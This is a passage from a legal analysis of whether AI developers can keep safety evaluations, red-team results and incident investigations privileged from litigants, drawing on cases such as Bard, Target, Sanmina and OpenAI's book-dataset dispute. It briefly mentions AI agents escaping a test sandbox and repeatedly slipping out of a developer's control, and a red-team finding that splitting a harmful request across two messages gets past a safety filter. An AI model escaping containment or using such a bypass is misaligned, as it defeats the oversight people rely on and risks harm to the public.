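| Circulation | About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and an accountant | About 12 employees |
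| Result | Produced to the plaintiffs | Protected |

The judge in Arizona compared the disputed report with Lehmann's earlier ones. Each earlier report examined a single incident, and the one from March 2004 was four pages long with one statistical calculation. Federal regulations required Bard to investigate product failures, but the judge found that they did not require the detailed comparison Lehmann made for the lawyers. Lehmann and the in-house lawyer who supervised him had also testified about why they did the work, and the patients' lawyers had questioned them under oath.

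Bard did not have to prove that it had used the report in a lawsuit or that the report contained legal analysis. Litigation also did not have to be imminent, as long as Bard reasonably expected it. This helps AI developers, since a biologist's comparison of five models could be work product even if it never mentions the law. But the developer would need evidence like Bard's, including earlier tests that differ noticeably from the one it wants to protect.

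### Prompts written by lawyers

*Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the copyright case in which authors' lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing, offers a different route to protection. According to K&L Gates' *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work-Product Doctrine* (2026), the plaintiffs gave OpenAI the prompts they had relied on in their complaint but withheld the rest. The court held that the unused prompts, the account data and the test results were opinion work product, and that the plaintiffs had waived protection only for the prompts and outputs they used in the complaint.

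The ruling is valuable to developers because it covers results as well as questions. Someone reading ChatGPT's answers could often work out what the lawyer had asked, even though the answers were not a lawyer's thoughts.

It would help much less with the biological-weapons test, because the biologists' questions reveal little about any lawyer's strategy. Even if a lawyer ordered an extra run because of a lawsuit, the score would probably be only fact work product, though the lawyer's reasons for ordering the run could be opinion work product.

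OpenAI could also test ChatGPT with its own prompts, so it didn't have to rely on the authors' tests. Someone suing over an unreleased model is in a weaker position because they can't readily test it themselves.

### When nobody can repeat the test

If the 62% report somehow qualified as fact work product, the plaintiff would have to show substantial need and undue hardship to obtain it. The patients suing Bard failed to show this because they had the same data as Lehmann, and experts in related cases had already done a similar analysis. They complained about the cost of hiring experts, but the judge did not consider that an undue hardship in large, well-funded litigation.

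A plaintiff's chances against an AI developer would depend on what happened to the checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the evaluators tested.

If the developer has deleted the model version it tested, the plaintiff's argument is very strong. No expert can rerun the test, and *Hickman* gives the unavailability of witnesses, a similar problem, as a possible reason for production. The developer could offer the released version as a substitute, but that version may have had months of further training, and the public can usually reach it only through filters that the evaluators had switched off.

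If the developer still has the checkpoint but never released it, the plaintiff could ask to test it under Rule 34. The developer might argue that outsiders should not run the model, but the more persuasive that argument is, the stronger the plaintiff's case for getting the existing transcripts. Producing the transcripts under a protective order would also be cheaper than repeating the test.

If the public can buy the tested version with the same settings, the case looks more like Bard's. The plaintiff can hire an expert to test it, and the developer can fairly argue that handing over its own results would only save the plaintiff money.

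A plaintiff may also need the report to prove what the developer knew, which no new test can establish. The patients suing Bard made this argument at a hearing, but their own briefs cited other evidence of the company's knowledge, and the judge did not think they should get the report merely because it would be more convincing. The argument would be stronger if the report were the only record of the score, but the dashboard entry and the engineers' messages would usually show the score too, and they would probably not be protected.

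Hiring a consultant who will not testify gives the developer some extra protection. Under Rule 26, an opponent ordinarily cannot question that consultant about what they found. A judge can allow it in exceptional circumstances, when the opponent has no practical way to get facts or opinions on the subject elsewhere. That might well be the case if the consultant tested a checkpoint that no longer exists.

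Claiming work-product protection can also make it harder for a developer to justify deleting models. A party that reasonably expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence, so a developer that says it ran a test in March because it expected a lawsuit may have to explain why it deleted the checkpoint in April. The patients suing Bard argued that the company could not have expected litigation because it had not yet told staff to preserve documents. The judge replied that a company can expect a lawsuit and still fail to preserve evidence. That reasoning saved Bard's claim, but a company would not want to rely on it when facing penalties for missing evidence.

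### A scheduled test, a complaint and an incident

The developer's biological-weapons test before release should not qualify for work-product protection almost anywhere, because the company runs it on every model. A standing order from the general counsel to prepare every score for the legal department would not change that. English courts once protected routine reports if a solicitor had asked that they always be prepared for his use, according to a 1939 textbook quoted in a footnote to *Hickman*. But under the reasoning in *Capital One*, such an order would not help a developer unless it also changed what the evaluators produced.

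A test run after a complaint may or may not count as preparation for litigation. Suppose a lawyer writes to the developer on behalf of a family who say the model told their son how to make a poison. That afternoon the safety team replays the conversation, confirms the answer and adjusts a filter. It does this with every report of a dangerous answer, so it would have produced the record in the same form without the lawyer's letter. The general counsel then asks an engineer to try the same question on the last four versions of the model and on three competitors' models, to help assess whether the family could prove negligence. If the company doesn't normally make such comparisons, this work resembles Lehmann's for Bard. The safety team could probably use the results to improve the filter without losing the protection, because Bard's staff also used Lehmann's findings.

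Whether testing counts as preparation for litigation also depends on the date and content of the user's complaint. A user who says the model is getting more dangerous but describes no injury has given the company little reason to expect a lawsuit.

An investigation after a serious incident has the best chance of protection, but OpenAI would still find it hard to argue that much of its work on the Hugging Face attack is protected. It could easily show that it expected litigation, as FirstEnergy did. It would be harder to show which material it would not have produced anyway, since its engineers had to fix the test environment and the company had to tell the affected organisations what had happened. OpenAI also published its own report and an independent one, which California could cite as evidence that the company had reasons to investigate besides defending itself in court.

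Much would therefore depend on the individual record:

- Logs of what the agents did in July are not work product. The computers recorded them as the tests ran, before OpenAI had an attack to defend itself over.
- An engineer's account of how the agents escaped, written so that colleagues could repair the sandbox, would probably fail for the same reason as Capital One's report.
- A lawyer's interview notes, or a reconstruction that lawyers ordered to find out whether a different sandbox would have held, would have a good claim to protection.

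The state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times could weaken OpenAI's claim to protect the engineers' accounts. If staff wrote up most of those episodes in a standard format and did the same in July, the July account would look like an ordinary business record, however serious the attack was. OpenAI would have a stronger claim to protect an analysis that its lawyers requested and that nobody had done for the earlier episodes.

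California may care more about what OpenAI wrote before the attack, because the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable. Sandbox reviews from the spring, or accounts of earlier escapes, would help show what the company knew. OpenAI could try to show that it expected litigation over a particular earlier escape, but most of those records would be much like the safety committee's minutes in *Dowling*.

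## Separating legal testing from training and release decisions

Courts protect tests that lawyers design for their own use more readily than tests that engineers run for engineering purposes. A developer could therefore try two-track testing, running one set of tests for its lawyers and another for ordinary business use. This could work for some evaluations, but probably not for those the developer uses to decide how to train a model or whether to release it.

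### Why the most useful results are the hardest to protect

The main argument against protecting safety evaluations is that the most useful ones are the hardest to protect. An evaluation is useful only if its results reach the engineers who can change the model and the people who decide on its release. Records made for those readers serve a business purpose, and courts generally refuse to protect business records.

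One objection to the first premise is that the lawyers could keep the report on the 62% score and simply tell the release committee not to release the model without stronger safeguards. That might be enough for a yes-or-no decision, but the engineers who build the safeguards need to know which questions the model answered and how. There is also some evidence that lawyers relay technical advice poorly. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. Investigators said that lawyers often garbled security recommendations or passed on only part of them, and compared the process to a game of "telephone".

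One objection to the second premise is that releasing a dangerous model is partly a legal decision. A committee that asks for the score may want to know whether release would be negligent, and under *FirstEnergy* it can act on a lawyer's answer without losing the privilege. But the committee would want the score even if it had no lawyer, so the score would still be a business record.

The conclusion is also too strong if it means that useful records are never protected. Bard's staff used their consultant's findings, and his report was still work product. Under the *Kellogg* test, a record can have a large business purpose and remain privileged. The argument is strongest for tests that a developer has already said it will use for business decisions.

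### Tests that developers' own rules require

Many developers have said this in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including timelines for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Another shared feature is a commitment to halt development if a model acquires dangerous abilities before the developer has suitable safeguards.

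OpenAI's rules closely link safety tests to decisions about development and release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders make the decision.

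OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies similar rules to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over a model. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations and compares the results with performance levels it chose in advance. It does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it records its reasons when it considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently because it thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

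Evaluations changed OpenAI's plans at least twice in 2026. In August it paused some training for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

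A plaintiff could use rules like these to prove why a developer ran a test. Workday protected its bias tests partly by representing that they were "not to be used in a business capacity", according to the ruling as quoted by Maatman and colleagues. A developer could hardly claim this about a biological-weapons test if it states on its own website that it uses the result in deciding whether to release the model.

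OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet California and European Union requirements, so a developer could describe tests under such a framework as legal compliance. Schwarcz and colleagues reject a similar argument about cybersecurity because they think a technical service remains technical even if the law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. They acknowledge some tension with a report by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group. They cite a ruling against Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014 after a data breach. The court called the audits "normal business functions performed on a regular basis", and it made no difference that Premera had put its lawyers in charge of them.

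### Target's two investigations

The usual model for two-track testing is the retailer Target's response to a data breach. Consumers began suing soon after Target announced the breach, and in early January 2014 the company set up a Data Breach Task Force to help its lawyers. Target's outside counsel hired a Verizon team to investigate. A different Verizon team investigated for several credit card brands, and the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

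Financial institutions that sued Target challenged 370 entries on its privilege log, arguing that Target would have had to investigate and fix its data breach even if nobody had sued. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes read a selection of the disputed documents privately before ruling in *In re: Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015).

Keyes protected most of the material still in dispute in that selection. Target's chief legal officer had sworn that the task force existed to inform the lawyers, and Keyes accepted that its work was "focused not on remediation of the breach". But he ordered Target to produce passages it had blacked out in emails from its chief executive to the board. The passages described Target's business interests after the breach. They neither sought nor contained legal advice, and Target had no evidence that the chief executive wrote them because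 of expected litigation.

Target's ordinary investigation also helped it protect its lawyers' investigation. Keyes held that some emails were work product and that the plaintiffs had no substantial need for them, because Target had already handed over forensic images of its systems and the other Verizon team's report. An AI developer could make the same argument if it had handed over its ordinary tests of the same model. Two-track testing therefore protects the lawyers' results partly by giving the plaintiff the business results, which may be more damaging.

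Lawyers sometimes cite *Target* for more than it decided. Keyes limited his order to the log entries he had reviewed, all of which he described as emails. Yet Eichen and colleagues write that the court deemed the lawyers' investigation privileged, and Schwarcz and colleagues describe the ruling as protecting a forensic report. Keyes also did not explain how important a legal purpose had to be for privilege to apply. Hogan Lovells' *Target court upholds attorney client privilege in cyber investigations* suggests that he applied a "substantial purpose" test, which would be easier to meet than the predominant-purpose test that Minnesota's highest court later adopted in *Polaris*.

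Few companies seem to have copied Target. The vast majority of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said dual investigations were not common after a breach. Target had a second investigation only because the card brands required one. Two-track testing might be more practical for an AI developer, which already has to run the business tests under its own release rules and would only have to add the lawyers' tests.

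Unlike Target, a developer testing a new model usually isn't already facing lawsuits, so before release it would have to rely mainly on attorney-client privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues mention one helpful precedent, in which a federal court in Georgia protected communications that a consultant had with lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's before a breach. The lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them analyse whether Arby's complied with the payment card industry's security standard.

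### Setting up two tracks

Eichen and colleagues recommended adapting Target's approach to AI red-teaming. No court had then ruled directly on privilege for such tests, and they warned of "no guarantees". The later rulings on Workday's bias tests and OpenAI's spreadsheet mostly support their advice, since both judges looked at what the lawyers had actually done.

Suppose the developer in the example has announced that the public version of its new model refuses to help anyone make a weapon. The release committee wants to know how dangerous the model is, while the lawyers want to know whether the announcement would break a consumer-protection law. The developer could separate the work as follows:

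1. **Engagement.** Outside lawyers write an engagement letter that sets out the legal question, and the legal department pays for the work. The evaluation team needs no letter, because the company's release rules already tell it to run the biological-weapons test.
2. **Team.** Different people work on each track. If one biologist worked on both, she might struggle to say at a deposition which test had taught her what.
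3. **Vendor.** The lawyers hire a red-teaming firm that does not already test the developer's models. A separate team from the usual firm might be enough, as it was for Target, but the two teams would have to avoid discussing the lawyers' work.
4. **Test questions.** The lawyers choose 60 requests that a customer would expect the model to refuse, and the firm tries them on the public version. The evaluation team uses its standard questions and switches off the filters. If the lawyers merely reran the standard test, a judge could reasonably ask what was legal about it.
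5. **Access list.** The lawyers list everyone who may see their results and tell those people not to pass them on. The evaluation team posts its score on the usual dashboard.
6. **Report.** The firm reports only to the lawyers, who explain which answers could make the announcement misleading. The evaluation team's report gives the 62% score and recommends safeguards.

Eichen and colleagues think the clearest path to privilege is for outside lawyers to do the testing themselves. That might be realistic for the 60 requests, since a lawyer can usually recognise a refusal, but much less so for the standard biological-weapons test, for which biologists must write the questions and judge the answers.

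The business track works as it would have without the lawyers. The 62% score exceeds the company's 50% limit, so the training team adds a stronger filter and the committee approves the release. The plaintiff can later get the score, the report and the engineers' discussion of both. Meanwhile, the red-teaming firm tests the version with the new filter and finds that it gives useful help with seven of the 60 requests. In all seven, the tester had split the request across two messages.

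### When a finding has to leave the legal track

The lawyers can deal with part of this problem themselves by advising the company to withdraw or narrow its announcement. The transcripts can stay with the legal team. The advice and the firm's report would have a good claim to privilege, though opponents could read the new announcement.

Changing the announcement would not fix the filter. Someone outside the legal team has to learn that split requests get past the filter before anyone can retrain the model or delay its release to fix the problem. The developer can either repeat the test on the business track or share the lawyers' finding.

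Repeating the test is safer for the privilege. Suppose a lawyer asks the evaluation team to check split requests, and the team writes 50 new ones and finds that five get through. The plaintiff could obtain the new requests, transcripts and score, as well as the engineers' plans for a fix. The lawyer's request to the team might be privileged if it contained legal advice, but a bare instruction to run a technical test might not be. The 60 requests and answers from the original legal test could remain protected. The plaintiff would learn about the flaw and when the engineers confirmed it, but might not learn that the lawyers had known two weeks earlier.

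Passing on the firm's report would be faster, but it would make the report look more like a document for fixing problems, as happened with Capital One's breach report. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, another court treated a report made for the lawyers of Experian, a credit reporting company, as work product even though Experian had given a redacted version to its internal incident-response team. But Experian had already suffered a breach, so it had a much better reason to expect litigation than a developer preparing a release.

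Even if the firm's report stayed protected, an opponent could much more easily discover what the engineers did with it. Their messages about the filter, their code changes and the retrained model's scores would be ordinary business records. Eichen and colleagues think an opponent could also question the engineers about the flaw, even if they learned of it only from a privileged report. Beeler protected Workday's results, but her reasoning would be hard to apply once engineers had used a result to retrain a model.

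A decision to delay the release creates more records. If the chief executive emails the board that a flaw in the filter will delay the launch by three weeks, the email will look a lot like the board updates that Target had to produce. The general counsel could send a separate memo on the company's liability, which would have a good claim to privilege.

The lawyers might try to avoid a paper trail by describing the flaw over the phone. About half of the breach lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed normally told security firms not to write a final report. But an engineer who took the call could still have to testify about what the model did, and would probably need the exact prompts in writing to fix the flaw. One breach investigator made a similar point about giving a client 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow.

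### Which evaluations a developer could separate

Two-track testing is most plausible when a specific law or contract determines what the lawyers need to measure and the company can train and release the model without seeing the results. Few safety evaluations meet both conditions.

| Evaluation | Could the lawyers run it separately? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias test of a hiring tool | Yes | Discrimination law determines which groups to compare |
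| Check for copied text in a model's answers | Yes, for the lawyers' own sample | Copyright law determines which similarities matter |
| Check of a public safety claim | Yes | The lawyers can correct the claim themselves |
| Replay of an attack to assess liability | Yes, if engineers investigate the cause separately | The lawyers choose what to replay |
| General red-teaming for bad behaviour | Usually not | The work has no specific legal question |
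| Biological-weapons or cyberattack test before release | No | The result helps decide whether to release the model |
| Tests and monitoring for unauthorised behaviour during training | No | Engineers may have to stop the training |

Bias tests can qualify for privilege even if a company runs them regularly. Workday appears to do so, as Favro notes, and it still kept its tests privileged. But if a developer's engineers used the same results to adjust the model every month, the lawyers would no longer be the only people who needed them.

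Monitoring during training is at the other extreme, partly because there is no time for lawyers to review the results first. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Engineers would need this documentation to continue training, which would make it very different from a private legal memo.

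Legal work is harder to separate from other work after an incident. National Law Review's *Dicey Application of Legal Privilege in Data Cases* recommends that a company run its main breach investigation without privilege, because customers and regulators will want the report. It would reserve privilege for a review of the company's security weaknesses and next steps, provided that the review is for litigation and not for management's general knowledge. The first recommendation suits AI developers well, but the second is harder to apply because managers and engineers need to know the next steps after a model escapes from a sandbox. The lawyers could withhold their own assessment of how a jury might view a missing safeguard, but the engineers would still need a list of safeguards to build.

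Legal protection for tests of harmful manipulation is also uncertain. OpenAI has not made these tests a firm condition of release, so its lawyers could run one without duplicating a test that the release committee needs. They would still need a specific legal question, such as whether a sales chatbot uses tactics that a consumer-protection law forbids. A general study of how well a model can change people's political opinions would be ordinary research, even if a lawyer requested it.

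## Losing protection by publishing results or relying on them in court

A developer whose lawyers ran their own test and kept the results to themselves can still lose protection later. It can waive attorney-client privilege by showing a privileged record to outsiders or to employees who don't need it. It can also waive either privilege or work-product protection by relying on the record in court. AI developers publish many test results, but most of those were never privileged, so publishing them gives up little protection. The greater risk comes when a developer is sued and wants to use protected results to prove that it was careful.

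### Showing a record to outsiders

A tax case shows that disclosure affects attorney-client privilege and work-product protection differently. Sanmina, a US company, deducted $503 million for what it considered worthless shares in a Swiss subsidiary. Its in-house lawyers had written two memos on the legal issues. Sanmina gave the memos to the law firm DLA Piper, which was estimating the subsidiary's value and cited them in a footnote to its report. When Sanmina gave the report to the IRS to support the deduction, the IRS demanded the memos.

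In *United States v. Sanmina Corp*, Callahan (2020) held that Sanmina had waived attorney-client privilege by giving memos to DLA Piper. The trial judge had found that Sanmina hired the law firm to value shares, not to give legal advice. According to the Daily Journal's *A new standard for determining waiver of work product privilege*, the court reasoned that any disclosure outside "the magic circle" is inconsistent with the privilege. But the memos were still work product, because DLA Piper was not Sanmina's opponent.

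A company can also lose work-product protection by giving material to a "conduit", someone likely to pass it to an opponent. *Ninth Circuit Adopts Work-Product Waiver Standard* (Presnell on Privileges, 2020) states that a judge should consider whether the company showed the material to some opponents and not others for its own advantage, and whether it could reasonably expect the recipient to keep it confidential.

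Suppose after the attack in the example, the developer's lawyers write a memo on which safeguards might have stopped it, and the developer shows the memo to METR. The developer would probably lose attorney-client privilege, but it could keep work-product protection if METR had agreed not to share the memo. The Ninth Circuit followed an earlier ruling that a company can show work product to an independent auditor without waiving protection, according to Global Compliance News' *United States v. Sanmina Ninth Circuit imposes narrow work product waiver* (2020). An outside evaluator resembles an auditor, except that evaluators often publish what they learn. If the contract let METR publish the memo's contents, the developer could hardly claim it expected to keep them from a plaintiff.

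The developer could also lose the privilege by circulating the memo too widely inside the company, but it would probably keep work-product protection, since its own engineers are not its opponents.

### When one disclosure opens other records

An opponent who obtains one privileged record will often ask for everything else on the subject. *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, limits such requests. Under Rule 502(a), if a party waives protection by disclosing a record in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if:

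- the party waived protection intentionally
- the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject
- the two "ought in fairness to be considered together"

The committee that drafted the rule wanted to reserve this wider waiver for unusual cases in which a party puts protected information into a lawsuit "in a selective, misleading and unfair manner". For example, a developer's lawyers might run two tests of a filter in the same week and file only the favourable result in federal court. A judge could then order the developer to produce the other. Most courts read "same subject" narrowly, according to Presnell on Privileges' *This is a “Big Deal”* (2019), so disclosing a memo about biological weapons would be unlikely to waive protection for one about cyberattacks.

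An accidental disclosure never leads to this wider waiver. Under Rule 502(b), it doesn't waive protection even for the disclosed record if the company took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to correct the mistake. A federal judge can also order that disclosures connected with the case don't waive protection, even if they were careless. A developer would want such an order if it had to hand over millions of transcripts with a few lawyers' emails among them.

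Rule 502(a) does not cover a report on a developer's website or a memo sent to a British government institute, so courts would apply their ordinary waiver rules to those disclosures. Under California's statute, waiver depends on whether the client disclosed a significant part of the communication, with no fairness test. But state courts must follow Rule 502(a) when the disclosure was to a federal agency, so OpenAI could invoke the rule in California's suit if it had given such an agency a lawyer's memo.

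### Sharing records with a government institute

Some companies have argued for selective waiver, which would let them show a privileged record to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in a dispute over Superman. Marc Toberoff, a Hollywood producer and lawyer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators when a lawyer at one of his companies took copies of confidential files and sent them to DC Comics. DC Comics later sued Toberoff, who asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. The prosecutors subpoenaed the documents and promised in a letter not to give them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. Toberoff handed over all of them unredacted, and DC Comics immediately asked for the same documents.

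O'Scannlain (2012), in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation*, held that Toberoff had waived any privilege. The privilege exists so that clients will be frank with their lawyers, whereas selective waiver would only encourage them to share documents with the government. One federal appeals court had accepted selective waiver in 1978, fearing that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing. Every other federal appeals court that had since considered it had rejected it, and companies had kept hiring them. The prosecutors' letter did not help Toberoff either, because a promise made years later could not have encouraged anyone to speak frankly when seeking the advice.

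Toberoff also argued that the subpoena had forced him to disclose the documents. Forced disclosure does not automatically waive privilege, which matters for reports that a law requires. But Toberoff had asked for the subpoena and never tried to redact anything.

Courts have almost entirely rejected selective waiver, but McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that more courts have been issuing Rule 502 orders that purport to allow it. Those orders concern disclosures connected with a pending lawsuit, so they would not help a developer that gave records to an institute before anyone sued.

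A developer can usually send test results to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation without losing any privilege, because its scores and transcripts were business records that were never privileged. Attaching a lawyer's memo, for instance on whether the 62% score breaks a public promise, would waive privilege over the memo, and a confidentiality agreement would probably not prevent that. Because the center is part of the federal government, Rule 502(a) would normally limit the waiver to that memo. The developer could not count on the same limit if it sent the memo to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is not a US agency.

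The agreement would be more useful if the memo were also work product, because it would help prove that the developer expected the institute to keep the memo from opponents. This argument would be much weaker if the developer was already in a dispute with the same government.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Neither normally reveals legal advice. According to Wachtell Lipton (2025), the Sixth Circuit found that FirstEnergy's disclosures to the government and its auditors did not waive protection, partly because the company had shared "bare conclusions from the investigation" and not the substance of its lawyers' advice.

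The developer in the example might publish any of these statements:

| Statement in the system card | Likely effect on privilege |
|---|---|
| The model scored 62% on our biological-weapons test, so we added a filter. | None, because the score was never privileged |
| Our lawyers separately check our public safety claims. | None, because it reveals only that the checks exist, as with Workday's fact sheet |
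| We concluded that the release was lawful. | Probably none, because it does not reveal what the lawyers said |
| Our lawyers advised that the filter satisfies consumer-protection law because it blocks most requests. | Waives privilege over that advice |
| In a test for our lawyers, the filter blocked 53 of 60 requests. | Waives protection for that result, and perhaps for the related transcripts |

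The last statement is the riskiest for a developer using two-track testing. Publishing the figure would waive privilege over it and, because potential plaintiffs could see it, work-product protection too. A plaintiff would then ask for the transcripts of the seven failures. The developer could reply that it disclosed only a number, not the lawyers' choice of questions, but a judge might find it unfair to advertise the 53 successes while hiding how the other seven got through.

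Citing a lawyer's memo in a footnote can also forfeit protection. Callahan held that Sanmina could not cite its lawyers' memos in support of its valuation and then stop the IRS from checking them. Sanmina had to produce the factual parts, though not the lawyers' opinions. A developer could face the same argument if its risk report cites a lawyer's memo as evidence that a model is safe. The comparison is imperfect, because Sanmina gave its report to the agency that was challenging its deduction, while a developer usually publishes before any dispute begins. The developer could avoid the problem by citing the engineers' test instead.

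### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

The copyright litigation in New York tested whether OpenAI had waived privilege by giving a reason for deleting two datasets. OpenAI had made the datasets, Books1 and Books2, for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using pirated books that an employee downloaded from Library Genesis in 2018. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022, and in March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had done so "due to their non-use".

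At a deposition in January 2025, Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying for OpenAI, said that company lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer further questions about it. In June the company tried to replace its 2024 letters with versions that left out "non-use", and in July it told the authors it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

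On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang found that OpenAI had waived privilege on three grounds. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, she ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion and to let the authors question those lawyers under oath. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her as calling the messages "likely probative of willfulness".

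OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order. At a hearing in January, he said the company's changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February 2026, Stein rejected all three grounds.

| Issue | Wang, November 2025 | Stein, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving "non-use" as a reason | If every reason was privileged, OpenAI had disclosed a privileged one | The phrase revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI waived nothing |
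| Changing position | OpenAI made its privilege claims a "moving target" | OpenAI was "inartful" but always claimed privilege over its lawyers' communications |
| Denying wilful infringement | The denial amounted to a claim of good faith | A denial alone does not put the company's beliefs about the law at issue |

Stein's treatment of "non-use" helps developers that explain their decisions in public. A company can announce that it delayed a model because of a test result without exposing what its lawyers said about the delay, but it cannot later treat that explanation as secret. Stein said OpenAI's counsel improperly stopped Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts, although he did not think this justified finding a waiver.

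### The price of keeping the privilege

Wang's third ground would have been the most damaging to other AI companies. She reasoned that a jury was "entitled to know the basis for OpenAI's purported good faith" (quoted in Legal Reader). OpenAI (2025) objected that, under this reasoning, plaintiffs could destroy any defendant's privilege by alleging wilful misconduct and waiting for a denial. It added that neither good faith nor advice of counsel was among its 21 affirmative defences.

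Stein agreed that at-issue waiver requires more than a denial. The authors had to prove wilfulness, and OpenAI could dispute their evidence without relying on its lawyers' advice. But OpenAI would waive privilege if, for example, it offered testimony that employees believed their conduct was lawful, because the authors would then need to see whether its lawyers had told those employees otherwise.

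OpenAI kept its privilege partly by giving up that kind of testimony. Its lawyer told Stein, "we are not presenting a good-faith defense." Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but a court can reduce them to $200 if the infringer proves that it acted in good faith. OpenAI can still argue that the authors have not proved wilfulness, but it has given up trying to prove that it acted in good faith.

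Under Wang's order, OpenAI would have had to give up both its good-faith defence and "any factual arguments" against wilfulness to avoid waiver. Stein held that it could keep the factual arguments.

The trade was probably worthwhile for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reported that the messages could expose it to billions of dollars in damages if they showed that it knowingly broke the law. A company whose lawyers had studied the question carefully and approved what it did would give up more, because their advice would be its best evidence of good faith and it could not show a jury only the helpful parts.

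### Proving careful testing in a negligence case

If the plaintiff in the biological-weapons example claims negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer could therefore deny the claim, say nothing about its tests and keep its privilege. But after hearing detailed evidence about the attack, a jury that is told nothing about testing may well conclude that the developer did little of it.

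The developer would do better to present its business tests. It could show the jury the 62% score, explain that it added a filter, and call the engineers who built the filter. Those records were never privileged, so using them would not waive privilege over the lawyers' separate test of 60 requests. Rule 502(a) would not give the plaintiff that test either, because it applies only after a party has disclosed something protected.

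This could be unfair, because the jury would see the engineers' favourable tests of the filter but not the seven failures that the lawyers found. The plaintiff could argue that the developer had put all its knowledge of the filter at issue. But under the federal appeals court decision that Stein followed, a party waives privilege by relying on legal advice, and the advice's relevance alone is not enough.

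The developer's witnesses would still have to be careful when testifying about what the company knew. If the head of safety testified that the company knew of no way past the filter, the plaintiff could ask whether anyone had told her that splitting a request across two messages might work. If the lawyers had warned her, she could not truthfully say no, and refusing to answer would make her earlier testimony look misleading. A judge might strike that testimony or find that the developer had waived protection. If the engineers had confirmed the flaw themselves, the plaintiff would have their records anyway.

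A developer could not safely use the lawyers' test as evidence of care. If it told the jury that the filter blocked 53 of 60 requests, it would almost certainly have to produce the whole test, including the failures. It might cite *Tremblay*, where the authors withheld their unfavourable tests, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). But the developer would have a much weaker case for withholding the rest, because it would be asking a jury to trust results that the plaintiff cannot repeat.

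Testimony that the company's lawyers had reviewed the testing and found it adequate would be just as risky, because the plaintiff could then demand the review. An engineer could more safely testify that he expected the filter to work. Because that belief is about the filter rather than the law, his testimony would not expose legal advice unless he had based the belief on something the lawyers told him.

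Stein's ruling would only be a guide in such a case, because state law usually governs privilege in negligence claims and some states may define at-issue waiver more broadly.

The developer also has to decide early whether to claim privilege over a test, because if it withholds the test throughout discovery and then tries to use it at trial, the judge can exclude it. A developer that expects to defend itself by showing that it tested carefully therefore has good reason not to claim privilege over its main safety evaluations, even if it thinks a court might accept the claim.

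## Laws that require developers to test and disclose

Some laws now require developers to publish or report the results of their safety evaluations, so developers cannot always keep them confidential. California's law is already in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws make attorney-client privilege and work-product protection harder to claim for the tests they cover, though none of them abolishes either protection.

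### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

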